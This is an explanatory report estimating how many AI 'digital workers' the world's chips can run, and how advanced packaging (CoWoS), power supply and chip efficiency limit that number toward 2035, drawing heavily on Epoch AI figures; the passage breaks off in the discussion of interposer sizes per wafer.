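# Chip packaging, electricity and semiconductor physics as limits on AI computing and digital workers to 2035

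## What is digital workforce capacity, and where do packaging, power and physics enter it?

Digital workforce capacity is the number of digital workers that the available computer chips could run at once, whether or not anyone uses them. A digital worker is the amount of running artificial intelligence (AI) that does as much as one person working full time, on tasks the AI can do. Forecasters like the measure because readers can compare a few million workers with a company's payroll or a country's labour force, whereas a figure such as 20 million AI chips means little to most of them.

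Discussions of how far the number of digital workers could grow by 2035 often focus on three physical constraints: advanced packaging, electricity and semiconductor physics. Advanced packaging, the elaborate assembly process that joins an AI chip's processor to its memory, limits how many chips join the stock each year. The electricity available at suitable sites limits how many chips can run at once. Semiconductor physics limits how much computing a chip can do with each unit of energy, and therefore how much each running chip can produce. Because these are different quantities, ranking the constraints requires a calculation that includes all three.

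### Capacity, ability and use

Digital workforce capacity covers only tasks that AI can already do, so a large capacity does not mean that an equal number of jobs is about to disappear. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has estimated that OpenAI's chips could support several million digital workers, but it warns that this does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of several million employees. If AI could only translate documents, a million digital workers would be a million translators, and adding hardware would not make any of them able to do accounting.

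Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of AI's effect on the economy, distinguishes the share of tasks that AI can do (the extensive margin of automation) from the number of digital workers available for each of those tasks (the intensive margin). Computing used for training, which builds an AI model from data, mainly expands the set of tasks, while computing used for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output, mainly adds workers.

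Capacity also differs from the amount of work people actually give to AI. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output in two ways. Based on its chips, OpenAI could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word). Based on its message traffic, it was generating around 20 trillion. The estimates roughly agree, but only the first measures capacity. Adoption surveys are even further from measuring capacity, because they count a person who asks one question a month the same as one who keeps ten programs busy all day. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, puts population-level adoption of generative AI at close to 53% within three years of its mass-market launch.

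### Why forecasters count workers

The practice of counting AI capacity in workers comes from growth economics. Labour limits output, and a stock of AI chips can double in a year, which a population cannot. In GATE, labour on a task is the number of people doing it, plus the number of digital workers if AI can do the task. The economy combines all the tasks with capital and natural resources to produce output. Investment can increase labour as it does machinery, because part of that output buys more chips, which run more digital workers, who produce more output.

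GATE also treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the rest. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, and tasks substitute for one another poorly (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Under GATE's formula, even an unlimited number of digital workers would then only double the economy's effective labour if people stayed in their old tasks, and quadruple it if everyone moved to the half that AI cannot do. The number of digital workers is therefore a much weaker measure of their economic effect than it seems, until AI can do a wide range of tasks.

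If AI can eventually do every task, the model produces growth of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year during the period of automation. Epoch AI rightly advises against reading this as a precise prediction. At its default settings, the model immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI development, and it assumes that software without a body can replace people at every task. For these reasons the growth rates are not a very good guide, though the model's mechanism is still useful.

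### The capacity identity

GATE divides the computing available for a task by the computing that one worker's output of that task requires. Writing out where the available computing comes from gives an identity that starts from hardware:

digital workers = installed chips that have power × computing per chip × share used for inference × utilisation ÷ computing needed per worker

Computing per chip is measured in arithmetic operations per second, usually written FLOP/s, for floating-point operations per second. Because chips differ, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets one H100e at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. The kind of work also matters, because a chip's rated arithmetic speed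 leaves out its memory and its links to other chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that includes both.

The share used for inference excludes chips busy with training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates this share at about 44% for OpenAI, but the worldwide figure is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the global total at the end of 2025. Some of the rest is used to choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds, which is also inference but yields no digital workers, although the owners could in principle use many of those chips for other work.

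Utilisation is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves. For inference, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30%, partly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model processes a long text. Operators also keep some chips in reserve for busy hours. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, allows 50% for this. Chips that are idle for lack of customers still count towards capacity, since they could run if there were demand.

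The last term in the identity, the computing needed per worker, is the least certain. It is the number of operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens per working day. A model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter. Active parameters are the numbers, set in training, that the model uses for a given token. On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, performs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Tokens per day depend on how we define a person's work. If work is thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a day's work is about 240,000 tokens. If it is completing software tasks that researchers have timed with human programmers, GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work. 01.me assumes 100 tokens a second through a 40-hour week, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. The highest of these figures is more than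 thirty times the lowest, so the estimated number of digital workers varies by the same factor.

The computing needed to run each digital worker also varies by task. In *GATE*, it rises exponentially with the task's difficulty, and rises further if developers have not trained a large enough model. If a task calls for ten times more training computing than the largest model has had, each digital worker on it needs 10 to 100 times the usual computing to run. Beyond a certain gap, no amount of extra computing at the running stage can make up for the missing training. Any single figure for computing per worker is therefore an average over some mix of tasks.

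In this example with invented numbers, a country has 1 million AI chips, each of which does 10^15 operations per second and needs 1 kilowatt, including cooling. Its data centres have 0.8 gigawatts, or 800,000 kilowatts, so only 800,000 chips can run. Half of them do inference at 20% utilisation, which gives 8 × 10^19 useful operations per second. A digital worker uses 4.3 million tokens a day at 200 billion operations per token, which averages about 10^13 operations per second over 24 hours. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a capacity of 8 million digital workers. The table changes one thing at a time from this starting point.

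| Change | Chips installed | Power | Chips running | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million | 0.8 GW | 0.8 million | 8 million |
| 0.5 million more chips | 1.5 million | 0.8 GW | 0.8 million | 8 million |
| 0.2 GW more power | 1.0 million | 1.0 GW | 1.0 million | 10 million |
| Chips twice as fast, at 2 kW each | 1.0 million | 0.8 GW | 0.4 million | 8 million |
| Chips twice as fast, still at 1 kW | 1.0 million | 0.8 GW | 0.8 million | 16 million |

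Power is the binding constraint here, meaning the one that limits output, so extra chips would not increase output. Faster chips help only if they do more work per watt. If the country had had 3 gigawatts to spare, the fast, hot chips would have doubled its digital workforce from 10 to 20 million.

### From wafer to powered hall

A chip begins as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how machines in a fabrication plant build circuits on the wafer by depositing a layer of material, coating it with a light-sensitive chemical, shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etching away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeating the process through hundreds of steps. The patterned wafer then typically goes to a different facility, where machines cut it into rectangular pieces, called dies, and test them.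 TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes nearly all the dies for leading AI chips.

A processor die can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory dies stacked and connected vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. TSMC joins the processor and memory using a process called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). The processor die and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, a base with coarser wiring. The whole assembly is called a package. The H100 package holds one processor die and six memory stacks, though the most common versions use only five of the stacks.

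The package goes onto a circuit board, and several boards go into a server along with ordinary processors and network equipment. The servers are stacked in racks that fill a hall, which needs cooling and heavy electrical gear before it can operate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Stargate Abilene, a Texas site for OpenAI, will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle.

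### Stock and flow

The chips in those halls are a stock, and the packages that leave the factory each year are a flow into it, which CoWoS affects. The supply of dies, the supply of memory and the capacity of the packaging lines each limit the number of new chips per year, and the lowest limit sets that number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) similarly says that the whole supply chain grows only as fast as its slowest part. If packaging falls short, finished dies and memory are held until there is capacity to package them, or go into other products.

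In *GATE*, the stock grows by each year's additions and shrinks by depreciation of about 30% a year. At that rate, if additions stay constant, the stock levels off at a little over three years' worth of them. But the 30% covers obsolescence as well as breakdowns, and an obsolete chip still computes. Its owner has reason to unplug it mainly when power is short and a newer chip would make better use of the same supply. Where electricity is plentiful, the depreciation rate used to count digital workers may well be lower than 30%.

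Most AI chips are new because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of the year, so about 13 million of them were sold within those twelve months. Some were not yet running at the end of the year, because chips take time to install. If they take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running, and if they take two, about 12 million were.

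Power limits the number of running chips, which is the smaller of the number installed and the number that the available electricity can support. According to TechRadar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because he lacked "warm shells", buildings ready to receive them. Such chips count as sold but add no digital workers. They also lose value while they sit unused, because better chips keep coming out.

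### Watts, watt-hours and operations per joule

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a watt-hour is the energy used at that rate in an hour. An appliance that draws 1,000 watts all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt (a billion watts) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (trillions of watt-hours). Data centre developers speak of gigawatts because a grid connection must cover the most a site will draw at any moment. National energy statistics are usually in terawatt-hours per year. Dividing terawatt-hours per year by 8.76 gives the average draw in gigawatts, which understates the connection a site needs. For example, a site that averages 70% of its peak draw uses only 6.1 terawatt-hours a year for each gigawatt of connection.

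Power figures also depend on which equipment they include. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 accounts for 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and 1,453 watts with the other computing equipment in the hall. These figures are for IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. For 99 large AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, Epoch AI puts total power 20% to 50% higher, at 19 to 24 gigawatts. A forecast in gigawatts can therefore be out by half if it is unclear whether it means IT power or total power.

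Since a watt is a joule per second, a chip's operations per second divided by its watts give its operations per joule, and this is where physics enters most directly. Physics also bears on computing per chip, through the size of a die and the number of transistors that fit on it, but that matters most when chips are scarce. When power is scarce, the number of chips drops out of the identity altogether:

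digital workers = power × operations per joule × share used for inference × utilisation ÷ computing needed per worker

By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 does about 1.4 trillion 8-bit operations per joule of IT energy, and the GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, does about 2.4 trillion. A megawatt that runs 688 H100s can instead run GB200s with the computing capacity of about 1,210 H100s. A data centre that makes this switch can run roughly three quarters more digital workers on its existing power connection. How often its owner can repeat such a gain before 2035 depends on how much further physics allows operations per joule to rise.

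## How many digital workers can existing chips run, and how fast is that number growing?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. Each step of the estimate gives a value for part of the capacity identity, and together the steps give a ratio of workers to chips that roughly applies to other stocks of hardware.

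### From OpenAI's chips to 7 million workers

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, give or take 300,000. About 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100 equivalents, ran inference. At their full rated 8-bit speed, these would do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Utilisation of 5% to 30% reduces this to between 4 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI uses a round 10^25, which is enough for GPT-5 to generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

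Epoch AI blended this range with its traffic-based estimate of 20 trillion tokens a day. That estimate assumes about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside software that calls OpenAI's models. The blend has a median of 19 trillion, which is probably a little low as an estimate of capacity because traffic reflects only use.

Epoch AI also notes that Google's models were processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 32 trillion a day, and takes this as a sign that the OpenAI figure of 19 trillion is roughly right. This is a weak check because Google's totals very likely include input tokens, as Epoch AI later pointed out, whereas the OpenAI figure covers only the tokens GPT-5 generates.

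Most of the uncertainty comes from converting tokens into workers. If a person thinks at a rate of 240,000 tokens a day, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would be the work of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of software tasks from METR, a research organisation that times people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. At that rate, OpenAI has 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

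The published median of 7 million implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day. That is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale and eleven times the thinking-speed figure, so the thinking-speed method seems to have done little except raise the upper end of the interval. The METR figure deserves more weight because it is based on tokens spent on finished work, while the thinking-speed figure relies on the assumption that a person's inner monologue and a model's output are the same kind of thing. However, the METR figure covers only software, and Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take.

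Dividing 7 million workers by 480,000 H100e gives about 15 workers per H100e. The ends of the interval give 0.8 and 625 workers per H100e. Each H100e produces around 460 tokens a second, and each worker uses about 31 tokens a second, averaged over day and night.

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI chips at just over 15 million H100e. Epoch AI has since put the total at about 20 million for the end of 2025. If the same ratio held worldwide and 44% of the 20 million did inference on models like GPT-5, they could run about 130 million workers, with a range from 7 million to 5.5 billion. Nobody knows the worldwide inference share that precisely, so even the middle figure is rough.

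01.me's published count for the world's chips looks much smaller, at 6.8 million digital employees, almost the same number as Epoch AI has for OpenAI alone. The gap is mostly due to different definitions. 01.me counts AIs working at machine speed and estimates that each produces as much code and documents as 10 to 100 people. The total is then equivalent to 68 to 680 million people, a range that includes the 130 million. 01.me doesn't assume this advantage for clicking through ordinary desktop software, where the best agent it cites succeeded about as often as people did, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

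### The brain-based count

Some forecasters divide the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would run about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

Even the 70-fold gap overstates the disagreement, because the 100,000 simulated brains run around the clock, while each of Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers runs eight hours a day. The unrounded figure of 116,000 brains is equivalent to about 350,000 workers on eight-hour shifts, or one-twentieth of Epoch AI's number.

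The remaining gap arises because the brain method assumes that AI needs as much computing as a brain uses, whatever the task. GPT-5 needs only about 1 to 5 trillion operations per second to produce words as fast as a person thinks them, which is hundreds of times fewer than the brain figure. For tasks that models already do, there is no reason to prefer a guess about neurons to a count of the tokens the models use. The brain figure is more defensible for tasks that no model can do yet, because token use can't be measured for them.

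### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

In the October estimate, memory appears only as a reason for low utilisation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models memory directly, for a single open model, Kimi K2.6, running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million Blackwell-generation chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

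A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens in parallel and storing intermediate results for each one in the KV cache. It then writes the answer one token at a time, using the cache for every token. Both stages require arithmetic and moving data out of high-bandwidth memory. A chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of the two.

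The stages differ in how often the chips must fetch the model's parameters. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which occupy 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A rack of 72 GB200s can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. When reading prompts, the rack fetches them once for a whole batch of users, but the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond for each user with an 8,000-token prompt. With hundreds of users, arithmetic therefore limits how fast the rack reads prompts.

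To write 1,000 tokens, the rack makes the pass 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Fetching each user's cache adds half a millisecond. The arithmetic takes less time than that, so memory bandwidth limits how fast the rack can write.

Operators fill the gaps by starting to read the next batch of prompts while the memory is busy with the current answers. For a batch of B users with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, Epoch AI gets:

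time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory), in milliseconds

Up to about 870 users, memory determines the processing time. Most of that time is fixed, so each extra user adds very little. Beyond 870, the arithmetic units are fully used, and adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. Operators can increase output further with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. According to Epoch AI, this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

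Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs published by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and found that real systems achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Under those conditions, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second with short prompts.

The post's arithmetic has some slips, but they don't matter much. It gives the computing time for writing as 0.3 milliseconds per user and then uses 0.5, and it labels the 0.3 as the time for one token when it must be the time for all 1,000 tokens. Its formula for the average context while writing would give 4,500 tokens, although the calculation correctly uses 8,500. It puts a rack's theoretical output at 610,000 tokens a second in one place and 640,000 in another. Using 0.3 milliseconds throughout would raise the arithmetic ceiling in the formula by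 about 15%, which is small next to the effect of prompt length.

Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips together could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and 0.5 billion with 128,000-token prompts. The table converts these rates into numbers of workers using the thinking-speed figure, the 2.7 million tokens implied by Epoch AI's median, and the top of the METR range. It assumes that every chip runs inference and that Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5, which Epoch AI rates as about equally capable.

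| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 2.7 million | Workers at 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 7.2 billion | 640 million | 220 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 2.2 billion | 190 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 180 million | 16 million | 5 million |

The same chips run one-fortieth as many workers when prompts are sixteen times longer. The number of workers falls faster than prompt length rises because part of the arithmetic compares each token with all the tokens before it, and this part grows with the square of the length.

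At 2.7 million tokens a day per worker, the rows give roughly 80, 24 and 2 workers per H100e. Epoch AI takes 25,000 tokens as typical for coding agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. The October figure of 15 therefore looks reasonable for that kind of work. However, Kimi K2.6 has only 32 billion active parameters, compared with an estimated 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5, and an H100e would run fewer workers with a larger model.

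But the forty-fold penalty is probably too large for agents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips read the whole prompt afresh for every request. An agent sends nearly the same prompt each time, with a little more added, and the operator can cache the old part. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. A call-centre consultancy found that 96% of what its own agents read was old conversation.

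Caching a prompt saves the arithmetic of rereading it, but the chips must still fetch the whole cache from memory for every token they write. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache for a 128,000-token prompt would take up about 4 gigabytes. At 30% of rated bandwidth, a GB200 rack could fetch that much data about 40,000 times a second, enough to write 40,000 tokens. The published total for very long prompts implies about 10,000 tokens a second per rack. With perfect caching, very long prompts would therefore cut output about ten-fold rather than forty-fold, and the limit would be bandwidth instead of arithmetic. The post calls long requests "more deeply memory-bound" after showing that they use up a rack's arithmetic capacity sooner, at 130 users rather than 870. Its description is correct if the prompt is already in the cache.

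### An index for agent work

H100-equivalents do not measure any of this. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 and, according to Epoch AI, 76% more memory, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI researcher Jason Li described the organization's remedy, the Inference Performance Index, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. A Russian-language news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload as 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones per request. The May model left out this memory-heavy case. On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips had about 73% of the world's capacity for agent work in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing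 power.

The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI compared it with actual runs of a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output. Comparisons between chips would still be valid if every chip fell short by half, but if only the newest chips do, the index would overstate their performance relative to older chips.

Nvidia claims that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, but this is its best case, for one model at one speed target. Because a GB300 draws more power than an H200, the claim would mean an advantage of well over 20 times per chip, compared with 8 times on Epoch AI's index.

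### Agents are not workers

The largest published counts are of AI agents. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report on how many agents could run on the hardware shipped through 2027. Li and Bye convert projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 2025 to 2027, which they regard as the bottleneck in chip production, into GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, the most capable available. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion. These counts assume that all the chips are running, but Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay some of them.

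A concurrent agent in this count is one session of a model, running continuously. It runs 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each. Li and Bye use this ratio to convert their frontier agents into the equivalent of about 140 to 700 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion agents into 8 billion workers. They compare this with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

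Hours are a poor measure of work, though. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users find acceptable, writes 3 million tokens a day if it runs nonstop. A day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens in the METR range, so the agent equals 0.4 to 4 workers. At the 2.7 million tokens behind Epoch AI's median, it equals about 1.1 workers. The 33 to 171 million agents might therefore be better read as about 37 to 190 million workers, far fewer than the count by hours. Even this estimate is high, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish.

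The number of agents that chips can run also depends on how fast each agent has to be. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recordings of coding agents on a system and finds the largest number the system can sustain within set targets for speed and waiting time. With looser targets, the same chips could run more agents, each doing less. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, instead has fewer, faster agents. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing to run about 1 million copies of its best model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together, they would do the thinking of at least 50 million people.

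It is unclear whether anyone would pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Spread over a fifth of the frontier agents, that is $9 to $90 for each hour an agent runs, depending on which ends of the revenue and agent-count ranges are paired. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's time at $50 to $100 an hour, so at the upper end of the agent prices, an agent would have to do most of an engineer's work to be worth its price. Li and Bye note that the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year, and they do not rule out a glut.

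### How fast capacity is growing

Published growth rates range from 2.5 to about 10 times a year because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing capacity of all chips sold so far (8-bit) | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| Total memory bandwidth | Trend as of May 2026 | 4.1× |
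| Agent capacity of the chips sold each quarter | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 3.3× |
| Agent capacity of all chips sold so far | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× |
| Tokens processed by Google and by all providers | Year to spring 2026 | About 10× |

The figure of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its hardware research. It is the yearly growth factor for the total computing capacity of new chips, which doubles every nine months. The growth comes from both more chips and better ones. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing capacity doubled.

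The stock grew faster than this for some years. Epoch AI put its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, and it tripled in 2025. In its early years, a stock can grow faster than the annual additions to it. If a factory makes 1, 2.5, 6.25 and then 15.6 units in successive years, the total made grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching 2.5-fold. The recent figure of 2.6 for the stock suggests that its growth rate has nearly settled, so projecting the older rates forward will probably overestimate capacity. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies capacity by almost 400, and growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 100.

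Agent capacity is growing faster, but its growth should also slow. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that all the chips sold by mid-2026 have 4.6 times the capacity of all those sold by mid-2025, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. But the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year before, so the growth of the total should fall towards that rate. The gains per chip are also getting smaller. On the index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, while a chip from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

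The growth range of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold covers uncertainty about shipments, but the shortfall in the Kimi K3 test could change the estimate more. B300 and GB300 systems made up 47% of agent capacity in mid-2026. If only these systems fall short, delivering half of what the index predicts, and few of them had shipped a year earlier, growth would be about 3.5-fold.

The number of workers that the world's chips could run, with the same model doing the same work, grew between 2.6-fold and 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Growth was nearer the top of that range for work with long prompts. At the lower rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. If 44% of those are used for inference and each runs 15 workers, they could run a little over 300 million workers, subject to the same enormous interval as before. OpenAI's capacity has been growing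 faster than the world's, at about four-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Software adds to all of these numbers without new chips, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than the hardware that produces them. The ten-fold rate comes from Google's traffic and from an estimate for all providers, and some narrower measures show faster growth. Agents' use of tokens on OpenRouter rose 14-fold in the six months to August 2026, while people's use rose 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. These figures overstate the growth in work done because most of the agents' tokens are text being reread, which takes little computation. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the remaining tokens come from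 small models.

Epoch AI also estimated the possible demand from software engineers alone. If the roughly 14 million who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple can, they would need 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could meet that demand if prompts were short, but might fall well below it with the longest prompts. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, so at least one large developer had more demand than it could serve.

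## What does CoWoS packaging do, and why is its output hard to raise?

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate tokens, and CoWoS provides the dense wiring that high bandwidth requires. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processor dies did.

### Why the memory must sit beside the processor

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 wires, while a module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, uses 64 (Patel, Xie and Wong, *AI Capacity Constraints*, 2023). A processor with eight stacks therefore needs more than 8,000 data wires, plus others for power and control. The wires also have to be short, because a chip must charge or discharge the whole wire to send a bit. A wire of several centimetres takes far more energy than one of a few millimetres.

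A circuit board cannot fit that many wires into the space. If its lines and the gaps between them are each 0.1 mm wide, 1,024 lines side by side take up about 20 cm, while a memory stack is about 1 cm wide. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, reports that the company can make lines and gaps of 0.8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on silicon, which fits the same 1,024 lines into 1.6 mm. A board could spread its lines over many layers, but each line would still have to reach a contact on the chip, and those contacts are only 30 to 60 micrometres apart. The wiring in a package substrate is finer than a board's but still too coarse, so CoWoS needs an interposer.

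### From blank wafer to finished package

*AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how TSMC makes the interposer for CoWoS-S, the original version. TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, etches deep, narrow holes into it, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. The filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry power and signals vertically. On top, TSMC builds several layers of copper wiring and then tiny copper pillars with solder tips. The interposer has no transistors, but making it takes much the same equipment as making a chip.

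Machines then place processor dies and memory stacks face down on the wafer, using only parts that have passed testing. An oven melts the solder, which joins the parts to the pillars. Resin fills the gaps around the joints to protect them from mechanical stress, and more resin encases the dies. TSMC polishes the top flat, turns the wafer over and grinds the back until the interposer is about 100 micrometres thick, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. This exposes the lower ends of the copper vias, where TSMC adds larger solder bumps. It then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each on a substrate. A lid or stiffening ring goes on top, and final tests follow.

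Epoch AI assumes that all this takes about eight weeks, with a range of six to ten. A fault that shows up only in the final tests may by then affect eight weeks' worth of packages on the line.

### CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L

The versions of CoWoS differ in their interposers. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon. A lithography machine can print at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit, so a larger interposer needs several exposures whose wires line up exactly at the seams. Hu and colleagues write that using more than four masks greatly slows production and makes errors at the seams hard to control. TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists a maximum of 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 mm², for CoWoS-S.

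Defects are another reason to avoid large pieces of silicon. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer averages one fatal defect per 100 cm². About 75% of 28 cm² interposers would then have no fatal defects, compared with about 62% of 47 cm² interposers. Chip Scale Review (2023), a trade journal, considered the losses too high even at 3 reticles. That seems too pessimistic, since TSMC has sold interposers of that size, but concern about these losses explains why the company looked for another design.

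CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. These layers absorb stress by bending a little, but their copper lines are at least 2 micrometres wide. AMD designed its AI chip, the MI300, for CoWoS-R and then switched to CoWoS-S. Patel and colleagues believe it switched because of warping and heat.

CoWoS-L uses silicon only where dies need dense connections to each other. TSMC makes small silicon bridges, tests them, and sets the good ones on a carrier wafer among copper posts. It fills the spaces with resin and adds a layer of wiring on top. The dies go on as before, and the underside gets a second layer of wiring. A defect ruins one small bridge instead of an entire interposer, and TSMC doesn't have to join exposures, but it has more parts to place. Hu and colleagues built a test package with three processor dies, eight memory stacks and more than ten bridges.

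Nvidia first used bridges in the B200, which has two processor dies close to the reticle limit and eight memory stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). AMD's AI chips now use CoWoS-L too, and the market research firm TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt it in 2027, according to *集邦：隨光罩極限突破 台積電CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

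### How many packages fit on a wafer

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm². At 858 mm² per reticle, an interposer of 3.3 reticles covers about 2,800 mm², so area alone would allow 25 of them. But rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a circle, so only 16 fit if the interposers are square, lie in a plain grid and stay 3 mm clear of the wafer's rim.

TSMC plans much larger packages. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* lists packages of 5.5 reticles in production now, 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. However, TSMC's head of packaging, Jun He, gave 2029 for the 14-reticle package in an August 2026 speech. The table applies the same geometry to each size.

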